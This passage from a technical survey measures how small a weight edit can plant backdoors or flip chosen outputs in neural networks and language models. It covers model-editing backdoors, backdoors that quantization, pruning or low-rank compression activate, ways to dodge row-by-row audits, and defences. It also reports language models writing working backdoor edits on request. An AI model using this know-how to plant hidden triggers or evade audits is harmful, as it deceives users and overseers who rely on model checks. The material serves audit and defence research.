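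*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) handles longer lists of inputs by avoiding the exponential search. It separates two jobs that the weights normally do together, deciding which neurons are active and computing the values they pass on, and edits only the weights for the second job. The required outputs then become linear constraints, so standard linear programming software finds the smallest edit to a layer that satisfies them or proves that none exists. Editing an inner layer this way produces a modified kind of network, so the minimum does not apply to an attacker who has to edit a normal model file. For the last layer, the modified network is identical to an ordinary one because no neurons come after it.

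An auditor could therefore replace the fault sneaking search with an exact calculation. Finding the smallest last-layer edit that flips S images and protects the other R − S is a linear programme if the auditor measures the largest single weight change, and a convex quadratic programme if the auditor measures the L2 norm. Solving either one gives the true minimum or proves that no last-layer edit works. Repeating the calculation with more flipped images would show how the minimum edit to that layer changes with S, although an attacker who can edit every layer may need a smaller change.

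Repairs that must hold on a whole region of inputs are harder still. Wurm asks whether changing at most k parameters can make a network's output acceptable on every input in the region. He places this problem in a complexity class above NP, even when each weight can take only finitely many values. A solver has to guess an edit and then confirm that no input in the region produces an unacceptable output. A chosen-sample attack avoids that second step because it only has to check a finite list of samples.

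### Large language models

No one appears to have published a curve of the smallest L2 change against the number of chosen samples for a large model. The closest attack is in *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), which made language models give chosen false answers to selected questions. In the paper's example, the edited model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and still answers other questions correctly. The search flips one bit at a time and checks each candidate against unrelated text. It stops after at most 50 flips, and some attacks needed only a handful. *TFL* reports the number of flips but not the L2 norm of the weight change.

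Sequential fact editing is a poor guide to the smallest weight change that flips several samples, and results differ on how weight norms change as edits accumulate. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), the norms of the edited matrices rose throughout 2,000 edits to two older models, whereas Liu and colleagues saw them drop sharply between some steps.

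The joint edits to Qwen3-8B by Liu and colleagues are a better guide. They edited five matrices, whose norms can be combined by adding their squares. On the ZsRE facts, the sum of squares rose by 10,477 between 1,000 and 4,000 facts, by 10,632 between 4,000 and 7,000, and by 10,308 between 7,000 and 10,000. If the edits are roughly perpendicular to the original weights, their combined norm grew almost exactly as √n, a closer fit than for the most heavily edited matrix alone. On CounterFact, the increases shrank from 13,926 to 12,418 to 10,107.

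Extending both trends back to zero facts gives nearly the same original norm for the five matrices, about 397. On that estimate, installing 1,000 facts changed them by 15% to 17% in relative L2, and installing 10,000 changed them by about half. Extrapolating the √n rule to one fact would give a change of roughly 0.5%. That is a long extrapolation, and it starts from edits that also protect other text and push each new answer well past the point where it becomes the model's top choice, so a minimal attack on a single prompt could need a much smaller change.

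The same edits give the best evidence on how many samples a few layers can absorb. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the model still gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 72.5% at 1,000 edits to 70.5%. The tolerance of about ten samples that Zhao and colleagues found does not carry over to layers of this size. The new answers often depended on the exact wording, and the model gave them only 49% of the time when Liu and colleagues rephrased the prompts. This would not hinder a chosen-sample attacker who knows the exact prompt.

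## Backdoors that must work on every triggered input: measured costs

A backdoor has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen, so it is an attack on many samples at once. Each input adds two conditions, one on its triggered version and one on its clean version. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target, the edited model has to classify 9,000 triggered images as airplanes (the other 1,000 already are airplanes) and keep its predictions on all 10,000 clean images unchanged.

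The attacker computes the edit from a few inputs and relies on it working on the rest. The minimum edit size depends only on the inputs on which the edit must work. If an edit computed from 15 sentences also works on 5,000 others, its size is an upper bound on the minimum for all 5,015.

### A limit on every weight

Garg and colleagues look for such an edit by training the model further on clean and triggered inputs together. They add a triggered copy of every training input, labelled with the attacker's answer t, and minimise a loss with two parts:

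- for an input with the trigger, the cross-entropy between M′(x) and t
- for an input without it, λ times the cross-entropy between M′(x) and M(x).

Cross-entropy is small when the edited model M′ gives the wanted answer a high probability. The second part uses the original model's answer M(x) instead of the true label, so the training also preserves the original model's mistakes. λ sets how much clean behaviour counts. If a step moves a weight more than ε from its original value, the method moves it back to that limit, which keeps the L∞ norm of the edit at or below ε.

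The experiments date from 2020 and used small models. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a black patch of 5 × 5 pixels and the target was "dog". These are the results for the shallowest and deepest of three networks:

| Network | Limit ε | Relative L2 | Triggered images labelled "dog" | Clean accuracy | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 1.76% | 18.11% | 86.82% | 91.48% |
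| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 4.20% | 90.62% | 87.27% | 91.48% |
| ResNet-20 | none | 9.14% | 99.98% | 90.21% | 91.48% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 2.90% | 75.39% | 89.34% | 93.27% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 5.65% | 99.92% | 91.95% | 93.27% |
| ResNet-56 | none | 13.02% | 99.99% | 92.89% | 93.27% |

On ResNet-56, the unlimited search made an edit more than twice as large as the one at ε = 0.005 and raised the success rate by 0.07 percentage points. The unlimited edits are therefore far larger than the minimum. The limited edits may be too, because the method caps the largest single weight change and does not minimise the L2 norm.

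Tight limits on weight changes hurt clean accuracy. With ε at 0.002, ResNet-20 lost almost five points of clean accuracy although the trigger hardly worked, and loosening the limit recovered most of the loss. Garg and colleagues suggest that when the weights can change only slightly, the search improves the backdoor by sacrificing clean accuracy. The factor λ also controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and trigger reliability. On a film-review classifier with ε fixed, raising λ brought clean accuracy closer to the original but made the trigger less reliable.

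Deeper networks looked more vulnerable at ε = 0.002, but the comparison favours attackers of deeper networks because the same ε allows them a larger L2 change.

The text classifiers needed smaller edits. The trigger was a fixed word at the start of a sentence, and ε was 0.01. On three sentence datasets, edits of about 0.5% in relative L2 were enough for one type of network and about 2.4% for another. Success rates were 92% to 100%, and clean accuracy changed by between −4.2 and +0.5 points. The lowest success rate, 92.48%, counts reviews that were already positive, the attacker's target label. If those make up half the test set and all stay positive, the trigger flipped only about 85% of the negative reviews.

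Garg and colleagues conjecture that the image models needed larger weight changes than the text models because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the text tasks have two, so the backdoor must redirect inputs from more classes to the target. That is plausible, but the networks and triggers also differed.

### Editing a few layers of a language model

Fine-tuning a language model on poisoned data takes many samples and does a lot of damage to the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *BadEdit* by training GPT2-XL, an older language model, to label any film review containing a rare word as negative.

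| Samples available | Attack success rate | Fall in an unrelated question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73.65% | 24.94% |
| 150 | 89.49% | 27.06% |
| 1,500 | 97.37% | 26.31% |
| 67,349 | 99.37% | 29.00% |

BadEdit instead treats the backdoor as a fact to write into the model, using nearly the same formula as MEMIT. An ordinary fact needs one pair, consisting of a layer input and a new output, but a trigger needs several because the model represents the same word differently depending on the surrounding text. Li and colleagues take one pair from each of 15 sentences and spread the correction over a few consecutive layers. They add a second edit, computed from the same sentences without the trigger, to protect normal performance on the task. They also apply the edits in batches because the pairs interfere with one another when used all at once.

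Li and colleagues' attack took about two minutes and reached success rates of up to 100% on tasks that included text classification and fact-checking. They report small side effects on clean inputs and unrelated tasks, and the backdoor remained after later fine-tuning.

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) extended model editing from single trigger words with fixed outputs to concepts and more complex behaviour. Its method also changes a small, targeted set of weights and needs very little data. A concept may be harder to use as a trigger than a nonsense word, since ordinary text is full of related material on which the edit must not change the model's behaviour.

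### A few thousand weights in Phi-2

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made one of the sparsest edits to a large model. Tanveer's search followed the gradient of the target text and changed one row of a weight matrix at a time. After 300 steps, which took five and a half minutes, Phi-2 responded to the trigger with a short marker word. The edited model differed from the original in 6,092 of 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%.

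The L2 norm of the edit was 0.346. Tanveer does not divide this by the norm of the model, but if Phi-2's weights have a typical size of 0.02, the whole model has a norm of about 1,050, and the edit is about 0.03% of that. A single row of 2,560 weights would have a norm of about 1, so if nearly all of the change fell in one row, it altered that row by about a third.

Success here meant the marker appeared somewhere in one generated continuation. This is closer to a chosen-sample attack on a single prompt than to a backdoor test, which would add the trigger to many different prompts and count how often it works.

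Tanveer checked clean behaviour by measuring the KL divergence between the edited and original models' next-token probabilities on eight fixed prompts. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The mean divergence was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and both models ranked the same token first at every position. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds had a mean divergence of 0.0566, about 3,800 times as much.

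The location of the edit helps explain why so little changed. All the altered weights were in two tables with one row per token. The first turns each incoming token into a list of numbers, and the second computes the logit of each possible next token. A gradient search can change a row of the first table only if the attack text contains that row's token. If the token is a rare trigger, prompts without it never use the row, so changing the row cannot affect them. The change to the second table can affect every prompt, and probably accounts for the small divergence.

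This is the attacker's best case in the straight-line calculation, because clean inputs never contain the token and so their gradients don't involve its row.

### Why the edit stood out

The same edit changed few weights but still stood out in a row-by-row comparison with a clean copy of Phi-2. Tanveer measured the L2 norm of the change in each row, then calculated how many standard deviations it was above the average for that table. The highest of these z-scores was 226, and the test flags anything above 3.

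The score says more about how concentrated an edit is than about how large it is. If exactly one row out of N differs from the clean copy, its z-score is

√(N − 1),

however small the difference. Phi-2's token tables have 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, exactly the score that Tanveer reports. An edit a thousand times smaller in the same row would have scored the same. The test also depends on an exact reference. If an auditor had only a recomputed copy, rounding would make the other rows differ too, which would lower the score.

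An attacker can lower the score by spreading the edit over more rows. If k of the N rows change by equal amounts, each changed row has a z-score of √((N − k)/k), which falls below 3 only when more than a tenth of the rows change. Tanveer tried several restrictions of this kind on five models, including a cap on the z-score and a penalty for concentrated changes. None of the nine completed runs produced the target. This suggests that less conspicuous edits are harder to find, but each run had at most 5,000 steps, and the unrestricted attack had also failed on one of the models.

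A high score does not prove tampering either. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, the highest z-score was 14.08 after harmless fine-tuning and 14.64 after fine-tuning that planted a backdoor.

### Longer outputs and other models

Phi-2 never produced a longer target, text formatted as a request to use a software tool, in a search of 10,000 steps. In the main comparison of short and long targets, three of the ten models (GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B) produced the long one, taking 1.9 to 7.3 times as many steps as for the short marker. This fits the fact that each token of a longer answer has its own margin to overcome. But the number of steps does not measure the size of an edit, and a failed search may have missed an edit that works.

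Tanveer ran the attack on 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion weights. Eight produced the short marker at the first step size tried, two more did so with larger steps, and Gemma-2 did so for three of the four triggers tested. The other seven never produced their targets, though some runs were incomplete or used different targets. Most results come from a single run, and Gemma-2 would have looked resistant if Tanveer had tried only the trigger that failed, so the results do not show that one design is safer than another.

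Of the six edited models in the main comparison of clean behaviour, only Phi-2 had a divergence below Tanveer's limit of 0.01. Phi-4-mini also produced its marker, but its mean divergence was 4.678, and its top token matched the original model's at only 80% of positions.

### What eight prompts can miss

Eight prompts can reveal widespread damage, like that in Phi-4-mini, but they will usually miss rare errors. If an edit changes the answer to 10% of ordinary prompts, eight prompts drawn at random would all look normal 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, an auditor needs about 300 prompts if the edit affects 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%.

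Wang and colleagues' language-model experiment suggests how much damage a careful attacker might do. GPT-6 Astra's edit lowered accuracy on 7,600 news articles from 94.79% to 94.50%, a net loss of about 22 correct answers. A random sample of eight articles would have had about a 2% chance of including one of those 22.

The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. Tanveer's eight prompts were fixed in advance, and the comparison covered the next token at each position of the supplied text, not complete answers. A small difference in probabilities can make a long answer diverge. Ordinary prompts will not reveal a backdoor, however many there are, if none contains the trigger.

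### Edits written by language models

Wang and colleagues tested triggers on far more inputs, using 2,250 images for each of two image classifiers and 1,710 news articles for the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives the results for the five language models that wrote the edits. Before the attack, clean accuracy was 91.96% for ResNet-18 and 94.79% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Editor | Digit classifier: weights changed | ResNet-18: success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | Qwen: success | Qwen: clean accuracy |
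|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

All five editors reached 100% success on the digit classifier, and its clean accuracy stayed at 94.99% each time. This was probably easy because the trigger was a white patch in a corner that is black in almost every handwritten digit, so weights attached to those pixels can change with little effect on clean images. A rare token plays the same role in Phi-2. Photographs have ordinary content in their corners, and on ResNet-18 even the best successful edit lowered accuracy by 1.43 points.

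The number of changed weights poorly predicted whether an edit would plant the backdoor and how much damage it would do. Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million of Qwen's weights without planting the backdoor, while GPT-6 Astra planted it by changing 119,300. On ResNet-18, DeepSeek's edit did far more damage than GPT-6 Astra's, although it changed only 29,769 weights compared with 83,407.

Fine-tuning ResNet-18 on poisoned data changed nearly all of its 11.2 million weights and gave a success rate of 94.58% and a clean accuracy of 90.67%. GPT-6 Astra's edit worked more reliably at almost the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues do not report the L2 norm of any edit. The table covers only one returned model per editor and task, so it is weak evidence of how often a repeated request would succeed.

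### Lowering robustness without a trigger

Yu and colleagues wanted the edited model to stay accurate on ordinary images but fail when someone adds faint noise to them. The noise differs for each image, so there is no fixed trigger. They measured success by the fall in robust accuracy, which is the share of images the model still classifies correctly after an attacker adds the worst noise a standard search can find.

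The search first raises the model's loss on noisy images. It then minimises the loss on clean images divided by the loss on noisy ones, which restores clean accuracy while keeping robustness low. Each weight can move by at most a set percentage of its own size, so the L2 norm of the change is at most the same percentage of the L2 norm of the original weights.

| Limit per weight | VGG19: clean | VGG19: robust | ResNet56: clean | ResNet56: robust |
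|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 45% | 83% | 49% |
| 2% | 78% | 38% | 84% | 39% |
| 6% | 76% | 22% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 77% | 8% | 87% | 1% |

ResNet56 became more accurate on clean images as it lost its robustness. The attack partly undid the training that had made the network robust, and such training often lowers clean accuracy somewhat. A user who checked only clean accuracy might think the edited model was better. Random changes within the same 10% limit left robust accuracy at 34% for VGG19 and 45.5% for ResNet56, so the direction of the edit mattered much more than its size.

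Yu and colleagues also ran the attack on one image at a time, using 100 images that had withstood the noise. A limit of 2% was enough to make all of them vulnerable while their clean versions kept the correct labels. Attacking all images together required a limit of about 10% for a similar effect. This fivefold difference is only a rough guide to how much the limit must rise with more samples. Single images may need much less than 2%, the smallest limit tested, and the attack on all images also had to preserve general accuracy.

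In a third version, the edit had to make the model misclassify ordinary images of one class but stay accurate and robust on the other classes. On VGG19, an edit within a 2% limit cut accuracy on the attacked class to 11%, and one within a 6% limit cut it to 1%. ResNet56 needed a 10% limit to reach the same level. Images of one class have a lot in common, which may let a single edit change the model's predictions for many of them, much as a shared trigger does.

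### The sizes side by side

For each network from Garg and colleagues, the table below uses the edit with the smallest tested limit that reached at least 99% success. The table gives clean accuracy before and after the attack.

| Study | Model | Measure reported | Size | Inputs tested | Success | Clean accuracy | Is the size comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Word-LSTM, film reviews | Relative L2 | 2.34% | Whole test set | 99.15% | 80.78% → 77.60% | Yes, with the other relative L2 figure |
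| Garg and colleagues | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Relative L2 | 4.80% | Whole test set | 99.42% | 92.34% → 90.43% | Yes, with the other relative L2 figure |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | Limit per weight | 10% | Images with chosen noise | Robust accuracy 49% → 1% | 83% → 87% | Partly: caps relative L2, but the goal differs |
| Li and colleagues | Language models | Layers edited | A few | Several language tasks | Up to 100% | Small side effects | No |
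| Tanveer | Phi-2 | Weights changed; absolute L2 | 6,092; 0.346 | One triggered generation | Marker appeared | Eight prompts only | No, without the model's norm |
| Wang and colleagues | Digit classifier | Weights changed | 6 | 2,250 images | 100% | 94.99% → 94.99% | No |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Weights changed | 83,407 | 2,250 images | 100% | 91.96% → 90.53% | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Weights changed | 119,300 | 1,710 articles | 100% | 94.79% → 94.50% | No |

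The success rates are not fully comparable either, because Garg and colleagues count inputs that already belonged to the target class and Wang and colleagues leave them out. None of the sizes is a proven minimum.

Attackers also have reasons to avoid the smallest edit. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin point out in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that although large changes stand out in the distribution of a model's weights, a user can remove a backdoor made of small changes by fine-tuning the model or adding random noise to its weights. Similarly, rounding Phi-2's weights to 8-bit precision was enough to stop Tanveer's edit from producing the exact marker.

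Hong and colleagues pick neurons that the model does not need and strengthen their connections by hand until the neurons respond almost only to the trigger. They then connect those neurons to the target class. In the convolutional layers, they keep each new weight below the largest weight already in the layer, so that it does not look like an outlier. Their backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images across four datasets and lowered the model's accuracy by about 3%.

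Single-bit attacks, which flip one exponent bit of one weight, are the extreme of few but large changes.

### Does the cost level off?

The straight-line calculation predicts that the size of the edit needed for a shared trigger levels off as the attacker adds inputs. None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would keep the model, trigger and protected images fixed, find the smallest edit that works for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 triggered images, and compare the edits' L2 norms.

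The best indirect evidence is that edits carry over to new inputs. Li and colleagues computed their edit from 15 sentences. GPT-6 Astra used no task data, and its six-weight edit worked on all 2,250 triggered digits. The smallest edit that works on any number of those digits can therefore be no larger than this one. Zhao and colleagues' search, by contrast, changed 1,755 last-layer parameters to flip 16 chosen digits. That search was far from optimal and the networks differed, but we would expect a difference in this direction if triggered inputs share most of the change they need.

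Li and colleagues' fine-tuning results are also consistent with a weight change that grows more slowly than √n. Fine-tuning on 15 samples lowered the score on an unrelated question-answering task by 24.94%, and fine-tuning on 67,349 samples lowered it by 29.00%. If the weight change had grown as √n, it would have been 67 times as large with the larger set, and the damage would probably have grown far more. However, damage to another task is a crude measure of the size of the weight change, and it also depends on the length of training.

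Garg and colleagues' results are compatible with either view. Their 4.80% edit to ResNet-32 worked on nearly all of about 9,000 triggered images from other classes. If the required edit grows as the square root of the number of images, a typical single image would need an edit of about 0.05%. If it levels off early, a single image might need 1% or more. Finding the smallest edit that works for individual triggered images on the same network would help settle the question.

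The required weight change probably grows over the first few triggered inputs. BadEdit needs several pairs for one trigger word because the surrounding text changes how the model represents it. After those first few contexts, the size of the edit should depend mainly on the trigger. If the trigger is a token or a patch of pixels that clean inputs almost never use, a backdoor that works on every triggered input may need an edit only slightly larger than the hardest of those inputs needs alone. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the number of triggered inputs will push the required edit above the tolerance.

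## Checking whether the starting weights were prepared for a small change

Each minimum so far is measured from one particular set of weights. Two networks with the same design and accuracy can need very different weight changes to flip their classification of the same photograph. In the last-layer example, a sample with a margin of 4 and features of length 10 needed a weight change of 0.28. If the network's trainer had reduced that margin to 0.004, a change of 0.00028 would be enough. A minimum measured on a clean model therefore can't be used to estimate the change needed for another supplier's weights, even if the two models share a name and a design.

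In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) prepared image classifiers whose labels could change with no further change to the weights. They edited the classifiers until two classes almost tied on a chosen image, then searched for variants in which rounding differences between two graphics processors made the same file give a different label on each. Average success rates were 94% or higher, excluding one pair of devices that computed identical results, and the edited networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

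Near-ties are hard to arrange for many inputs because each image needs its own. Success rates stayed above 50% only for four or fewer images at once. Near-ties are also fragile. After one step of fine-tuning on clean data, 6% of the backdoors still worked in one network and fewer than 1% in the other two.

An attacker who wants to alter many outputs at once can prepare the weights for compression instead. Users compress models to save memory, commonly in one of three ways. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning sets some weights to zero (usually the smallest), and low-rank compression replaces a matrix with a simpler one built from fewer components. Compression can change the weights a lot, but the attacker doesn't have to make or hide that change, because the user makes it deliberately.

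### A backdoor that low-rank compression activates

Evans and Tanner fine-tuned models to answer correctly before compression, with or without the trigger. After compression, the models had to stay correct on ordinary inputs but give the attacker's answer on triggered ones. As a control, they trained ordinary backdoored models, which respond to the trigger before and after compression. They ran each experiment five times and report the averages.

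The table shows results for low-rank compression of the last layer only. On CIFAR-10 that layer has one row per class, so its rank is at most 10. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Model and data | Rank | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 → 8 | 10.1% → 96.2% | 85.9% → 85.1% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10 → 8 | 10.0% → 98.4% | 93.7% → 93.3% |
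| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 200 → 190 | 0.5% → 98.8% | 41.5% → 41.0% |
| Phi-2, SQuAD | 2,560 → 1,500 | 45.5% → 86.0% | 84.0% → 77.5% |

The 10.1% for the uncompressed VGG16 is probably due to the roughly one-tenth of triggered images that already belong to the target class, rather than to the backdoor. The 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet likewise matches one class in 200. Even someone who tested the uncompressed VGG16 with the trigger would have found almost no sign of the backdoor.

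The Phi-2 result is much weaker. The backdoor already worked on 45.5% of triggered questions before compression, and clean accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 91.5% for the control. Evans and Tanner also compressed one type of layer throughout Phi-2. At rank 2,000, attack success rose from 14.0% to 99.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.5% to 55.0%, which a user would notice. The control's accuracy stayed at 91.0% under the same compression, so the preparation caused the drop.

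The paper also reports nearly perfect activation in RoBERTa, a smaller language model. However, its averages and standard deviations for the prepared model are identical under low-rank compression and pruning, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Why removing a small component flips the label

A matrix is a sum of rank-one components, and low-rank compression keeps the k largest. Component i has a size σᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and an input direction vᵢ. Let z be the features that enter the last layer, and let δ be the list that subtracts the runner-up's logit from the correct one. Dropping the smaller components lowers the margin by

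s = Σ σᵢ (δ · uᵢ)(vᵢ · z), summed over the dropped components.

The label flips when s exceeds the margin. A component with a small σᵢ can still have a large effect if z points strongly along vᵢ. The attacker can therefore train the model so that the part that suppresses the backdoor sits in small components that have a large effect only on triggered inputs.

Evans and Tanner measured this effect on two samples. A clean sample had a margin of 19.24 and a triggered one had 8.21. Removing one component from the last layer, which cut it from rank 10 to rank 9, lowered the clean margin by 4.34, to 14.90, and the triggered margin by 16.74, to −8.53. Triggered inputs tend to share the part of their features that this component acts on, which explains how one change can flip nearly all of them.

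### Pruning tested on one image

Evans and Tanner trained ResNet18 in the same way for pruning. Attack success averaged 12% before pruning, 41% with a tenth of the weights removed and 96% with a fifth removed. The standard deviation with a tenth removed was 49 percentage points, so the backdoor probably activated fully in some runs and hardly at all in others.

They then checked one image against the margin–Lipschitz bound, under which a label can flip only if √2 L‖Δθ‖ is at least the margin. The image had a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L of about 564, so the threshold for ‖Δθ‖ was about 0.0032.

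| Weights pruned | Size of change, ‖Δθ‖ | √2 L‖Δθ‖ | Margin after pruning | Label flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 | No |
| 11% | 0.0168 (as printed) | 5.40 | 2.55 | No |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 | No |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 | No |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 | Yes |

The 11% row contains an error. Its change of 0.0168 would give about 13.4 in the third column, not 5.40. It would also be larger than the change at 12%, which is impossible because pruning 12% of the weights also removes all of the first 11%. A change of 0.0068 would fit both the third column and the neighbouring rows, so probably only one digit is wrong. Both values are above 0.0032, so the comparison with the bound doesn't change.

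The label stayed the same at 16% pruning and flipped at 17%, when the change was about 29 times the bound. The change could exceed the bound by this much because the bound is for a change in the most damaging direction, while pruning removes the smallest weights regardless of their effect on this image. At 17%, a change of the same size in the most damaging direction could have lowered the margin by 72.87 on the straight-line estimate, whereas pruning lowered it by 5.38, about 7% as much.

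That 7% is still a lot, because a random change of the same size, spread over about 11 million weights, would typically move the margin by 0.02 or less on the same estimate. The difference may be a sign that the starting weights were prepared, but pruning isn't random either. A fairer test would prune a clean ResNet18 to the same level and compare the two falls.

Evans and Tanner call 11% pruning a provable threshold below which there is no activation for this image, but the threshold depends on an estimated L. If the auditor has the image and knows exactly how the user will prune, running the pruned model is simpler and more reliable. The bound is more useful when the exact change is unknown. The result at one pruning level is a poor guide to the result at the next, as the fall from 1.23 to −2.83 shows.

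### From one image to a set

Another image may have a smaller margin or a larger L. With the same L and a margin of 0.4, the threshold would be 0.0005, and pruning a tenth of the weights would exceed it. To cover a set of samples, an auditor has to calculate the margin divided by √2 L for each one and use the smallest result as the threshold. The auditor can then compress the model at several strengths, measure ‖Δθ‖ each time, and find the strongest compression that keeps ‖Δθ‖ below the threshold. If the values of L are estimates, the result is only a screening test.

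Choosing the set of inputs is harder. The attacker prepares the model for inputs that contain a trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot include them. For example, a threshold computed from 10,000 ordinary photographs does not cover the same photographs with a white square in the corner.

Evans and Tanner's estimates for Phi-2 have the same limitation. Their straight-line method puts the lowest rank that leaves the outputs on their validation samples unchanged at about 1,900, and the more cautious Lipschitz bound puts it at about 2,100. Compressing to a lower rank changes the weights more. In the prepared Phi-2, compression to rank 2,000 throughout the model was enough for 99.5% attack success. That rank is above the straight-line estimate of 1,900, so the estimate is not a safe limit for every copy of Phi-2.

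### Language models prepared for quantization

Quantization rounds many nearby values to the same stored value, so each weight can move within an interval without changing the quantized model. Attackers exploit this by training a model to misbehave, then retraining it to behave well while keeping its weights inside, or close to, those intervals. The published model passes its tests, but quantizing it restores the bad behaviour.

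The intervals are small. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) measured average widths of 0.00068 for an 8-bit format and 0.0070 for a 4-bit format in a model with three billion weights. They also hid the behaviour using narrower intervals, averaging 0.00021 and 0.0018. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, these narrower intervals are about 1% and 9% of that size.

The attacks mainly targeted GGUF, a family of formats that people use to run models on their own computers. In one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the model mentioned McDonald's in 0.6% of its answers before 4-bit quantization and in 86.9% afterwards. Making it refuse harmless requests worked less well, with refusals rising from 1.4% to 24.2%.

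In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) trained translation models to swap friend and foe in military messages. For one model, retraining to hide this behaviour changed the weights by 9.9 in L2 norm, while quantization to NF4, a 4-bit format, changed them by about 362. The change that activates a backdoor can be far larger than the one that hides it. Dardini and colleagues don't give the norm of the original weights, so neither figure can be converted to relative L2.

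The backdoor's survival depended on more than the number of bits. Dardini and colleagues had designed that attack for an 8-bit format, where the model swapped 84.0% of the terms. It swapped 46.3% in NF4 but 5.1% in two other 4-bit formats. When they designed the attack for NF4, another translation model swapped no terms before quantization and 85.0% afterwards.

Later attacks are stronger. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared three attacks on four language models. On Gemma-2-2B, the first such attack on language models, from 2024, inserted the attacker's content in 37.8% of responses after quantization. The method from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) did so in 99.3% of responses after quantization and none before.

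*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) extended the threat to agents, which act by calling software tools. In six models, triggered inputs never produced the attacker's behaviour at full precision. After quantization, the attack succeeded 76% to 100% of the time in the format that worked best for the attack on each model and task. In one demonstration, two servers loaded identical files, but only the one that quantized the weights showed the malicious behaviour. A matching file hash therefore gives no protection if the publisher prepared the file for this attack.

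### Language models prepared for pruning

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, used a similar idea for pruning. They put the bad behaviour into weights that pruning would probably keep, then cancelled it with the 1% to 5% of weights that pruning would most likely remove. In many cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the cancelling weights.

Before pruning, the prepared Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 7.7%. Removing the smallest 20% of weights raised the prepared model's rate to 95.7% and the original's to 8.0%. Results varied with the pruning method and the attack's goal. A content-injection attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 98.8% of the time after one kind of pruning and 4.7% after another.

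### Checks on the compressed model

The most direct check is to run the same tests before and after compressing the model to the exact format the user will deploy. A clean model compressed in the same way is a useful comparison, because compression alone can weaken safeguards. One kind of pruning raised compliance with harmful requests from 7.7% to 29.0% in the original Qwen2.5-7B, and from 9.3% to 76.7% in the prepared version. Ordinary prompts can reveal constant refusals, but usually not the triggered backdoors of Evans and Tanner or of Liu and Yan.

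The uncompressed model may also show signs of preparation. Dardini and colleagues' translation models scored 5 to 6 points lower on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and a strict acceptance test could detect that loss. Poorly done fine-tuning with no malicious intent could also cause such a loss.

Seo and colleagues looked for traces inside the model by giving the original and quantized versions of each layer the same input and comparing the outputs. The outputs differed more in prepared models than in clean ones, and more of the difference was concentrated in a few directions. Their defence restores the original layer's output along the strongest of these directions, using only harmless prompts and no knowledge of the attack. On Gemma-2-2B, it cut the insertion rate from 99.3% to zero. It also worked against a newer attack that uses a few very large weights to make others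 round to zero, which earlier defences largely failed to stop.

Correcting the weights directly can work too. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes a correction for the shift that quantization causes. Attack success fell as the correction grew stronger, whichever group of layers received it.

Adding random noise to the weights before quantization can disrupt the preparation. In the GGUF experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 per weight restored Llama-3.1-8B's original level of code security, while Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001. The larger amount made Llama noticeably worse at other tasks, so the user has to tune the noise for each model.

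Pruned models are harder to repair without knowing which weights the attacker used. When Egashira and colleagues put exactly those weights back into a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 92.3% to 1.3%. When they guessed the weights from the published model instead, compliance fell only to 35.7%.

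## Comparing attack size with numerical error in an audit of training

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE to audit outsourced fine-tuning. It recomputes parts of the training run and accepts differences from the provider's records up to a tolerance. Jin and colleagues argue from their single-sample attacks that a safe tolerance exists for the weights.

### How the audit works

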